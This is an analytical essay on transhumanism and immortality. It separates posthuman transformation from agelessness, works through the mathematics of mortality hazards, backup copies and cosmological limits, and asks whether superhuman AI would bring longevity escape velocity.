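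Under this definition, anyone who stays healthy for centuries is posthuman, so a forecast of such lives is also a forecast of posthumans. The reverse doesn't hold, because a being can qualify through cognition or emotion alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posthuman cognition has a 30% chance of arriving this century and posthuman healthspan a 10% chance, that the two are independent, and that emotion can be ignored. The chance of posthumans is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. If progress with brain implants doubles the chance of posthuman cognition to 60%, the chance of posthumans rises to 64%, but the chance of a posthuman healthspan is still 10%. A reader who knows that long life is one mark of a posthuman, and hears that posthumans have become much more likely, could easily conclude by mistake that long life has too.

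A posthuman healthspan, like Kurzweil's promise of living as long as one wants, gives people the option to keep living rather than immortality. Bostrom points out that someone might want this option even if they doubt they would want to live past eighty.

The stipulation that one capacity is enough does help Bostrom's own argument about value, which is that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He could make that case with healthspan alone, and he has plenty of evidence that people already want more of it. He cites a survey in which 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When a later question asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people gave the answer that sounded wise when the question was idle, and said what they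 wanted once it was practical.

Bostrom argues for enhancing cognition separately from extending healthspan. A person could want good health at 100 without wanting a mind that nobody today could understand. He observes that musically gifted people seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, and infers that further gains remain valuable even at the top of the human range. He acknowledges that this argument rests on anecdote and personal observation, so it is weaker than the one for healthspan, and a reader could accept either without the other.

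Critics also sometimes conflate immortality with radical transformation. Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, includes agelessness among the features of posthumans and says that transhumanists place such beings on "a higher ontological plane". The phrase suits Bostrom's imagined citizen of the future, who at 170 speaks a language for thoughts that no unaugmented human could have. Without the new mental powers, this citizen would be very old and very fit but still recognizably human, with familiar tastes such as a liking for Mozart.

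Claims about the effects of long life give better reasons than a definition does for thinking that it would transform people. Levin argues that our vulnerability to ageing is connected to many other parts of life, including anxiety about the future and the wish to live on through children, so nobody can confidently predict what life would be like without ageing. Bostrom makes a more hopeful version of the same point. In *What is transhumanism*, he suggests that Beethoven and Goethe, if they were still alive and healthy, might have become rigid old grumps but might also have reached levels of maturity that we can barely imagine. These claims could turn out to be false, and they are not evidence that anyone will live that long.

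Some philosophers tie mortality to being human at all. Blackford describes an exchange in which Niko Kolodny takes Samuel Scheffler to be claiming, at least on a moderate reading, that an eternal life would not be a human life. Kolodny asks why someone might not prefer the eternal life to the human one. Even if Scheffler is right, the claim applies only to endless lives, so it gives no reason to call a life of 300 years inhuman.

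### From the species to its members

A group can have properties that none of its members has. For example, a nation's average height can rise by several centimetres in a century without any adult growing. Popular accounts of the singularity often overlook this and make the invalid inference that we will be transformed because we belong to a species that will be transformed.

Evolution is the largest example. Blackford puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years, or 8,000 to 12,000 generations at 25 years each. Everyone in those generations has died except the people alive today. The earlier species from which ours descended changed even more, and all their members died too. Death even contributed to the process. Moravec's *After Life* (1989) describes Darwinian evolution as a blind process that advances by "burying its many mistakes and replicating its few successes".

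The conclusion would follow if the change worked on people who had already been born, and reached them before they died. Editing the genes of embryos would meet neither condition for anyone now alive. If a superintelligence redesigned every embryo conceived next year, the species would change faster than it ever has, but today's adults would age as before. So the speed of the singularity, which its advocates emphasise, is not enough to establish the conclusion. Even slow improvements in treatments for old people could help those now alive far more than a rapid redesign of embryos.

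The idea of radical transformation originally had little to do with personal survival, as the work of two British scientists shows. Both wrote about the future of the species before anyone spoke of a singularity. Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, is the gentler of the two. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not just through an individual here and there. He described the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed spiritual techniques, the exploration of human nature, better education, beautiful towns and a policy to check population growth. He thought that once enough people held the new belief, humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man, an early human known from fossils found in China.

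Huxley quotes Thomas Hobbes's description of life as "nasty, brutish and short" and lists disease and early death among life's miseries, but he never proposes to end death or even ageing. He says we owe a duty to generations to come, which assumes that people will go on being born and, presumably, dying. His comparison with Pekin man unintentionally implies the same, since the change from Pekin man to us took many generations.

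The crystallographer J. D. Bernal discussed individual death in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), where he wrote that the religious future of the soul "fades before the Utopian future of the species". He did not count long life as transformation. Doctors and eugenicists might one day produce beautiful, healthy and long-lived people, he wrote, but "they do not touch the alteration of the species". That would require changing either the heritable material or the living body. He thought the first method was slow and limited by flesh and blood, and preferred the second, which could work on people already born.

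Bernal begins with people who have everything medicine can offer, live for 120 years on average and increasingly feel the burden of mortality. Sooner or later, he supposes, an eminent physiologist will break his neck and have to choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. Bernal then generalizes this case into a normal course of life. A person would spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, supply it with blood by machine and connect its nerves to new sense organs and limbs. This would postpone death for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, "but not forever".

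Immortality first appears in Bernal's account when several brains are joined so that they permanently share thoughts and memories. Barring catastrophe, this compound mind would never die. Like a species, it would outlive its members, who would die and be replaced after passing nearly all their memories and feelings to the group. Bernal thought the members would mind death much less because each would feel part of the whole, though he insisted they would keep a certain individuality. The newspaper notice *The Man of the Future* took him to mean that science would abolish man's "separate individuality". Whether a member survives through its stored memories depends on what it takes to remain the same person. In a later stage, synthetic parts replace brain cells and give the mind "a practical eternity of existence", but Bernal adds that consciousness may finally vanish as humanity turns into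 light.

Bernal thought his scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening. He suggested that the transformed might be a class of scientists and technicians, about ten per cent of the world's population. The rest might stay on Earth in comfort, in a "human zoo" so well managed that they never realized they were in one. He also considered that the transformed might find the others a nuisance and reduce their numbers.

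### Machine successors

Bernal's transformed beings start out as people, but the successors that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988) need not. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec expected cultural change to sweep humans away and their own "artificial progeny" to take over. He did not regard this as oblivion, since the culture would continue.

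Moravec saw that this does not settle what would happen to the reader. In *After Life*, adapted from the book, he says that some people expect to live for aeons, and that long life "loses much of its point" if they must spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He then asks whether "you and I, personally" can share in the new world. He rejects genetic engineering because it would only produce a second-rate kind of robot, still made of protein, and he rejects putting a human brain in a robot body because the brain would keep its limited intelligence. He settles on moving the mind into a computer by replacing the brain layer by layer. The machines would take over even if that procedure proved impossible, so Moravec needs one argument for the transformation and another for personal survival. Even his survivors do not stay separate for long, because they trade memories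 until each remembers mostly other people's experiences.

Some people in the technology industry reportedly welcome successors of this kind. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he often comes across AI workers who think it "would be good to wipe out people". The same article describes a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Its host, Daniel Faggella, said that researchers and founders of AI companies attended. This is weak evidence of how common the view is, because Lanier was giving an impression from conversations and people may have attended the symposium without sharing the view.

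The philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who want something better to replace our species are hoping for human extinction. Torres's Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts them with philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want our species to vanish and leave no similar creatures behind. Torres counts Google co-founder Larry Page among those who want a replacement. Page was also involved in the launch of Calico, which Levin cites as an example of Silicon Valley's interest in agelessness. If Torres is right about him, Page has backed both longer human lives and the end of humans, which is consistent only if the two are separate projects or if he expects people to become posthuman themselves.

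In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres notes that if "humanity" includes our posthuman descendants as well as *Homo sapiens*, our species could die out without any "human extinction". A writer could therefore campaign against human extinction and still accept a future with no members of our species. Torres directs this argument at Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who warn that AI may kill everyone. The distinction is sound, and anyone who promises that humanity will live forever should say which meaning they intend.

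A species can end because all its members die while others take over, or because all its members turn into something else. Nobody need die in the second case if people survive the change, but Agar warns in *Humanity's end* that the most drastic forms of cognitive enhancement might kill the people who undergo them. Bostrom's thesis is about changing living people. He defends both the claim that posthuman lives would be good and the separate claim that it could be good for us to become posthuman. An objection to replacing people does not automatically count against letting them change.

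Critics of Torres have complained about this kind of blurring. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with several other outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL, and Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such movements, Ćirković (2026) calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Someone who only wants to live to 500 in a well-repaired body does not want machines to replace humans.

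Torres's worry regains some force if only a few people can convert. Bronstein points out that people who cannot get malaria treatment today would not be offered the choice to be enhanced. Agar fears that the enhanced would then treat everyone else much as humans treat chimpanzees. Very long lives might make this worse, since he argues that people with many more years to lose would have a reason to test medical treatments on those with fewer.

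### What a successor offers the living

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on such an extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, such as the deaths and suffering it involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the world would be better without us. Someone who holds a further-loss view might think that machines with rich lives would make up for part of what was lost, and a pro-extinctionist might think they would more than make up for it. Neither would have shown that a person now alive gains anything, because that person would be dead however happy the machines were.

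People care about what outlasts them, and Moravec's description of machines as our children appeals to that. Parents may die more contentedly if they expect their children to flourish, and an engineer might feel the same about a machine. The living might also benefit from the machines' work before any handover. But none of this is immortality, any more than having children is. Moravec himself regretted that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us", and successors who inherited our libraries would not recover them.

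People still conflate the hope of having descendants with the hope of living longer. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that an AI researcher from Europe heard the host of a Silicon Valley dinner tell his guests how lucky they were. As the researcher paraphrased it, they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. In this account, uploading is both a substitute for children and a way for the guests to go on living. If a guest gave up having children for this reason and the upload turned out to be somebody else, the guest would have neither descendants nor a longer life.

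## What counts as immortality

People who promise a longer life may mean anything from a few extra years to an endless existence. Evidence for one of these promises can be no evidence for another, so at least five states need separate names.

### Five states

The most modest form of life extension is higher life expectancy, a rise in the average length of life. If a quarter of all children die at birth and everyone else dies at 80, life expectancy is 60. If doctors save all the children, it rises to 80, although still nobody lives beyond that age. A longer maximum lifespan means that the longest lives get longer, as they would if someone passed Jeanne Calment's 122 years. That could happen while the average hardly moved, for instance if a treatment worked for only a few hundred people.

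Agelessness means that the risk of death stops rising with age, though the risk may still be high. A person whose risk stayed fixed at 10% a year, a typical figure for someone in their late eighties, would be ageless but could expect to live only about ten more years. Agelessness brings a very long life only if the risk stops rising early or if treatment lowers it to a youthful level.

The promise of living as long as one chooses requires safety from every unchosen death, including accidents such as being killed by a falling tree, and a way to die when one wants to. Some people would choose to live for ever, and for them the promise, taken literally, includes never dying, which is the only thing that counts as immortality in the strict sense.

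Being unable to die and not ageing are different conditions, and neither guarantees the other. In *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift imagined the Struldbrugs, who cannot die but go on ageing until they have lost their teeth, their memories and their friends. Medicine might one day produce people who do not age but do eventually die. Ross (2019), in the dissertation *Transhumanism*, writes that transhumanists want to engineer a being who "no longer dies", yet the chapter on death treats human immortality as "a-mortality". The chapter concentrates on Kurzweil, who wants a digital immortality, and the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who wants doctors to keep rejuvenating the physical body. If de Grey's plan worked, it would deal with ageing, but people could still die in accidents.

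Philosophers also distinguish an endless life that a person could end, often called contingent immortality, from one that a person could not end, often called necessary immortality. The difference matters most to people who fear that endless life would become unbearable, since contingent immortality would let them end it. A rejuvenated body would offer at most contingent immortality. Necessary immortality appears mainly in religion and myth, although backup copies might unintentionally come close to it.

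### The mortality hazard

The mortality hazard is a living person's chance of dying within a year. It now rises steeply through adult life, but in an ageless person it would stay level or fall. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts the hazard for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at roughly 0.05% to 0.08% a year, and treats a lifetime at that rate as a possible benefit of superintelligence. This section uses 0.07%, or h = 0.0007.

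The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. For a small hazard this is very nearly

S(t) = e^(−ht).

If the yearly risk of death stays constant at h, the expected remaining life is 1/h years, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. When h = 0.0007, that is about 1,400 years. About half of the people with this risk would live another 1,000 years, because e^(−0.7) is 0.50, and about 1 in 1,100 would live another 10,000, because e^(−7) is 0.0009. If everyone now alive had this risk, about one of the eight billion would probably be left after some 33,000 years.

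At a death rate of 0.05% a year, the expected lifespan is 2,000 years, and at 0.08% it is 1,250. Every halving of the rate would double the expected lifespan. Bostrom adds that most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents. An ageless population would therefore gain more from safer roads than from better medicine.

A perfect and permanent cure for ageing would still leave everyone mortal, because even a tiny constant risk of dying from other causes makes death certain eventually. With a constant hazard of h per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. A hazard of one in a billion per year gives an average life of a billion years, but the chance of living 20 billion years is about one in 500 million.

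### A hazard that keeps falling

To have a lasting chance of survival, a person needs a hazard that goes on falling, and falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard differs from year to year. Getting through all the years means getting through each in turn, so the chances multiply:

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If h, the chance of dying in a given year, is small, the chance of surviving that year, 1 − h, is very nearly e^(−h). Multiplying these yearly chances adds the exponents, so the chance of surviving all the years is about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazards. If H grows without limit, that chance approaches zero and death is certain, but if H stays below some finite total, there is some chance of never dying.

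If the annual hazard of death starts at 0.07% and halves every 100 years, the hazards of the first century add up to about 0.0505, those of the second century to half as much, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, the total for all time is about 0.101, almost all of it from the first few centuries. The share of these people who never die is therefore e^(−0.101), or about 90%.

Death can also be certain even if the hazard keeps falling forever. If it drops to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, the total hazard grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, a sum that rises more and more slowly but has no limit.

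| Hazard, starting at 0.07% a year | Alive after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | Never die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 0.09% | Practically none | None |
| Falls to ½, ⅓, ¼… after 100, 200, 300 years… | 85% | 72% | 52% | None |
| Halves every 100 years | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, everyone dies, but some people live so long that the average lifespan is infinite, so an infinite life expectancy is not the same as immortality.

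The share of people who never die depends heavily on how fast the hazard falls. If it halves every 1,000 years instead of every 100, only about 36% of people never die. If it halves every 10,000 years, only about 1 in 24,000 never do. The halving also can't stop. On the 100-year schedule, the chance of dying in a given year from any cause, including war, asteroids and engineers' mistakes as well as disease, has to be below one in 10³³ by the ten-thousandth year. It is hard to see how anyone could make a single body in a single place that safe.

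### Backup copies

In theory, backup copies could get around the problem. Bostrom mentions that people who uploaded their minds and made periodic backups might live vastly longer than 1,400 years. *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies*, a technical report by Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), is devoted to the idea.

A simple model shows why keeping several copies of a person is attractive. Each copy has a 0.07% chance of being destroyed in any year, independently of the others, and at the end of the year the surviving copies replace any that were lost. The person dies only if all n copies are destroyed in the same year, which has a chance of 0.0007ⁿ. On average, this happens once in about two million years with two copies and once in about three billion years with three.

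Those hazards are tiny but constant, so the person would eventually lose every copy. Adding a few copies as time passes makes that very unlikely. Suppose someone keeps three copies for the first 1,000 years, four until year 10,000, five until year 100,000, and one more for each further tenfold increase. Each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but its yearly hazard is more than a thousand times smaller, so the total hazard stays finite. The chance of ever losing every copy is about one in three million, and the person would need only twelve copies until the trillionth year.

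The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a war could destroy them all at once, as could a software flaw copied into every backup or an owner who stopped paying for storage. If such a shared disaster happens once in a million years on average, even a person with a thousand copies can expect to last no more than a million years. Copies around different stars would share fewer disasters, but updates between them would take years. A restored person would also lose everything since the last backup, and they would have survived only if a copy is the same person as the original.

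Safe copies of a person also make it hard for them to die on purpose, as Kurzweil recognized. Someone who could not destroy every copy would have moved from contingent towards necessary immortality without choosing to.

### What physics allows

The risk of death can keep falling only while there is somewhere to live and energy to live on. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out whether life could last forever. He wrote that physicists who discussed the end of the universe at the time sounded apologetic about it.

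In a closed universe, expansion turns into collapse and the rising heat kills everything. Dyson thought that burrowing into the Earth would delay this by only a few million years. He saw more hope in an open universe, which expands and cools forever, but if consciousness depends on flesh, blood and liquid water, life there would still use up its galaxy's energy and die. Dyson, who called himself a philosophical optimist, assumed that only the structure of a mind matters, so a mind could survive through a drastic change of body, moving into other materials and working at very low temperatures.

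Dyson also assumed a scaling rule, which he admitted nobody could test. A mind at half the temperature thinks at half the speed but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. A mind that kept cooling might therefore think forever on a finite supply of energy. However, the heat it produces falls with the square of the temperature, while the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it can no longer get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for a growing share of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept.

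If a society's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−α), its total experience adds up like the sum of t^(−2α) over all time, which is infinite if α is at most ½. Its total energy use adds up like the sum of t^(−3α), which is finite if α is above ⅓. Dyson chose α = ⅜, which satisfies both conditions. He estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in a few hours. Experience would accumulate more and more slowly, with ten times as much taking 10,000 times as long.

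Dyson also pointed out that a digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up. He wrote that "To be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", because people would have to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experiences. He proposed an analogue memory, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, observers could measure that angle to more and more digits, though the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of time.

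In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space grows. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that a universe dominated by this energy has a faint background radiation whose temperature never drops. A mind could not cool below that temperature without using energy for refrigeration, so Dyson's scheme fails.

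Krauss and Starkman went on to argue that Dyson's hibernation scenario fails in every expanding universe. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, however long it waits. The alarm clocks that end each hibernation use power, and eventually one will break while nobody is awake to mend it. A mind with a finite memory also has to erase old data, which gives off heat. They still allowed that creatures with a metabolism like ours might in principle last more than 10⁵⁰ years. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that his core argument holds for analogue computers even if it fails for digital ones. The same work also notes that his scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

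Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, narrowed the disagreement. Dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration, need not be a cosmological constant. If it thins out fast enough, the background radiation cools quickly enough for Dyson's hibernation to work, even though the expansion still accelerates. They also offered a speculative answer, as they called it, to the argument that a finite mind must run out of states. But while the expansion accelerates, matter for building memory keeps moving out of reach, so a mind could compute for ever but store only finitely many memories. They concluded that life might be immortal but "any individual is doomed to mortality".

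Cosmologists now disagree about whether dark energy is constant. Galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with other data, suggest that dark energy has recently weakened. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possible futures. Dark energy might regain its strength, and the universe would expand until a "Big Rip" tore it apart. It might fade almost to nothing, and the universe would keep expanding under the influence of ordinary and dark matter. Or it might turn negative, and the universe would collapse in a "Big Crunch". The fading case suits Dyson's proposal best because the background would keep cooling, but the objections about collecting energy and broken alarm clocks would remain.

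Some models favour a collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits a model in which expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in about 20 billion. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) finds a 93.8% probability that the energy of empty space will settle at a negative value, which would eventually cause a collapse. That percentage depends on the model and on assumptions about its starting values, and the best fit to the data lies in the other 6.2%. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June that the acceleration continues. None of this threatens a life of 1,400 years, only the claim that someone will never die, so Vinge's hedge about a lifetime as long as the universe can be made to last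 was sensible.

### Transformed or not, ageless or not

Agelessness is the strongest of the five states that medicine alone could deliver, so it is the one to compare with radical transformation. For this comparison, transformation has to mean a great change in something other than length of healthy life, especially in the mind. Bostrom's definition already counts a vigorous 300-year-old as posthuman, so using it would automatically make agelessness a radical transformation.

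| | Not ageless | Ageless |
|---|---|---|
| **Not transformed** | Present humans | People rejuvenated but otherwise ordinary |
| **Transformed** | Cleverer descendants who live 80 years | Kurzweil's merged humans |

If de Grey's treatments worked, his patients would be ordinary people who did not age. They would live for about 1,400 years on average, with the same tastes, kind of memory and family relationships as people have now. Cleverer descendants might come from parents who edited the genes for intelligence in their embryos but not those that affect ageing. These descendants could understand things that no present human can, and still grow old and die at 80.

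Neither description is contradictory, so neither "radically transformed" nor "ageless" implies the other by definition. The defence that mortality is central to human life does not change this, because the rejuvenated people are still mortal. At any constant risk of death, they all eventually die.

The table does not refute the sufficiency link, because the link is a prediction about which cells people will end up in. Someone who believes that transformation brings agelessness expects that greater minds would soon learn how to stop ageing and do so, so the cleverer descendants would not keep dying at 80 for long.

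That prediction becomes harder to defend as the promised lifespan grows. To let people live as long as they choose, the greater minds would have to prevent accidents and violence as well as ageing, and give everyone a safe way to stop living. To make anyone literally immortal, they would have to keep the sum of all future hazards finite in a universe that allowed it. Intelligence might help a great deal with the hazards, but advances in medicine cannot change the cosmological constant. The proposed escapes go beyond known engineering. Dyson wondered whether people could break open a collapsing universe so that part of it expanded for ever, and Freese and Kinney mention travelling through wormholes or moving into a universe made in a laboratory. Krauss and Starkman, who discuss similar ideas, call them "vastly more speculative" than anything else in their paper.

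## Whether superhuman AI would bring longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which remaining life expectancy stops shrinking with age. People could reach it through medicine that rejuvenates them but leaves them otherwise ordinary. The idea did not originally depend on AI, but AI is the usual reason for expecting such medicine soon. On this view, AI may bring on the singularity, and it may separately speed up research on ageing enough for people now alive to reach escape velocity.

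### De Grey's argument

Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, a review of a book of essays on the economics of longer life, complained that leading experts on ageing expected too little. The biologist David Sinclair had recently told the bioethicist Leon Kass in a radio debate that medicine could add only a modest amount to human life, perhaps 30%. Kass, who feared much longer lives, replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. De Grey welcomed the prospect that Kass feared, but thought Kass was right about the science. His own argument has four steps:

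1. Ageing comes from molecular and cellular damage that the body's normal chemistry leaves behind. De Grey sorted this damage into seven categories and proposed therapies to repair each of them, instead of just slowing its build-up.
2. The first therapies need not be perfect. If they lengthened healthy life by 30%, their first patients would gain about 20 years.
3. Twenty years is a long time in science, so researchers could use it to develop a second generation of therapies that gave another 30%.
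4. The patients would live to receive those therapies, gain more time, and reach the third generation.

A patient therefore needs only the next repair before the effects of the last one run out, not a complete cure. Kurzweil's bridges work the same way. Suppose each generation of therapy takes 20 years off a person's biological age. If a new generation arrives every 20 years, a person first treated at 60 is never biologically older than 60. If it arrives every 30 years, they are biologically ten years older at each new treatment than at the last, and reach a biological age of 90 at the age of 150. That falls short of escape velocity, but it is still 60 years later than they would reach it without treatment.

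De Grey expected human therapies to take at least 25 years and possibly 100. But he thought there was a high probability that, with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers could within ten years triple the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lives. That period ended in 2014, and no one had produced such mice.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

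Adult mortality roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Suppose a person's hazard is h today and that death rates at every age fall by a fraction r each year. After t years the person's hazard is

h × 2^(t/8) × (1 − r)^t.

The first factor after h is the effect of aging, and the second is the effect of medical progress. They cancel when 1 − r = 2^(−1/8), or about 0.917, so death rates at every age have to fall by about 8.3% a year to offset aging. At that pace they would halve every eight years, reaching 1/32 of today's level after 40 years and about a thousandth after 80. De Grey put the threshold at about 10% because he took mortality to rise by about that much with each year of age.

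The table follows a 60-year-old whose chance of dying this year is 1%.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Yearly death rate at 100 | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3% |
| 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% | 41% |
| 8.3% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 75% |

If death rates at each age fall by exactly 8.3% a year, a person's annual risk of dying stays where it was when the fall began. A 60-year-old could then expect to live about 100 more years, but an 80-year-old, whose risk is already near 6%, could expect only about 18. This is why de Grey thought that, if a 10% annual fall continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People who are already frail when the therapies arrive mostly die before the gains build up, while slightly younger people never become frail.

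Actual progress is much slower. Death rates at older ages in rich countries have fallen by roughly 1% to 2% a year in recent decades, and de Grey complained that the book under review had considered nothing faster than 2%. The rise in life expectancy gives a rough check. The demographer James Vaupel told O'Neill (2004), in *In Methuselah's Mould*, that life expectancy had risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840. If mortality doubles every eight years of age, a gain of a quarter of a year annually corresponds to a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. Escape velocity requires a gain of a full year annually, so medicine would have to advance about four times as fast as it has, and keep doing so.

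### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known recent argument that AI could supply the extra speed comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work. He rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world within days, which he calls "the Singularity", because intelligence runs into limits:

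- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- missing data;
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable for any mind;
- human constraints, such as the rules on clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

Even with these limits, Amodei guesses that AI would make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He expects this "compressed 21st century" to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. He writes that escape velocity may then let most people now alive live as long as they want, but that biology may not allow it. The following January, according to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said that if one believes doubling the lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, doing it in five to ten with AI is "not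 at all crazy".

The condition in that remark is doubtful. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, as he acknowledges, and few children in rich countries now die. Vaupel's trend would add only about 25 years in a century. Vaupel thought Japanese women's life expectancy, then 85, might reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". An extra 75 years would require death rates at each older age to fall to about 1/660 of their present level.

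Escape velocity does not depend on the doubling, however. If AI squeezed a century of ordinary progress into ten years, life expectancy would rise by 25 years, or 2.5 years per year. Half that speed would still be enough. Someone who entered the decade at 60 would leave it at 70 with the same risk of dying as a 45-year-old today. But if progress then fell back to its old pace, they would start ageing again almost as people do now. Escape velocity has to last for as long as the person hopes to live, and Amodei's forecast covers only five to ten years.

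The argument that superhuman AI would bring longevity escape velocity has four premises: that medicine can treat ageing, that a lack of intelligence is the main limit on research, that trials can become much shorter, and that treatments will reach people in time. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### Can medicine treat ageing at all?

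Animal experiments suggest that lifespan is easier to change than people once thought. The biochemist Cynthia Kenyon doubled the lifespan of nematode worms by altering one gene, and her laboratory later produced worms that lived six times as long as normal. She told O'Neill that our distant ancestors, who lived perhaps two weeks, would have laughed at the idea that their descendants would live 1,000 times longer.

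The population biologist James Carey objected that people who report such results often gloss over the side effects, which include permanent sterility, severe weight loss and distorted organs. He found it inconceivable that any therapy could extend life without changing anything else. Kenyon replied that her worms lived longer because of altered hormone signals, and that acting on those signals directly should leave the animals fertile. Carey may well be right about side effects in general, but they don't rule out extending life, and sterility would not deter many 70-year-olds from treatment.

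Amodei relies on drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and on turtles that live for 200 years. Even de Grey argued that when a treatment imitates the effects of a restricted diet, long-lived species gain about the same number of extra years as short-lived ones, not the same percentage. If so, a drug that gives a 50% gain to a rat that lives three years would add about 18 months to a person's life, though this may not apply to every drug Amodei has in mind. The turtles show that a vertebrate can live for two centuries, but they are born with that ability, and medicine would have to give it to adults who were not. Evidence from people, including the first attempts to reset old cells to a younger state, matters more than either.

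This premise does not depend on AI. If some forms of damage are beyond repair, a superintelligence would just find that out sooner.

### Is intelligence what research lacks?

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei infers that there are hundreds of similar discoveries that someone clever enough to see the connection could already make.

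AI's help with ideas does not seem to speed up every stage of research, which suggests that ideas may not be the main shortage. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds that about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall also notes that the study recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

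A growing backlog can help, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas does better choosing from 100 than from 20, as long as it can tell which are promising. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many deserved a test. He also described a "verification tax". Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the results, and scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share. Mathematicians can check an AI proof with software, but biologists have to check results in the laboratory.

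Protein design shows the same pattern in a single experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the task was to design very small proteins that would bind to chosen spots on five human proteins. A partner laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. Specialised biology software still handled some key steps.

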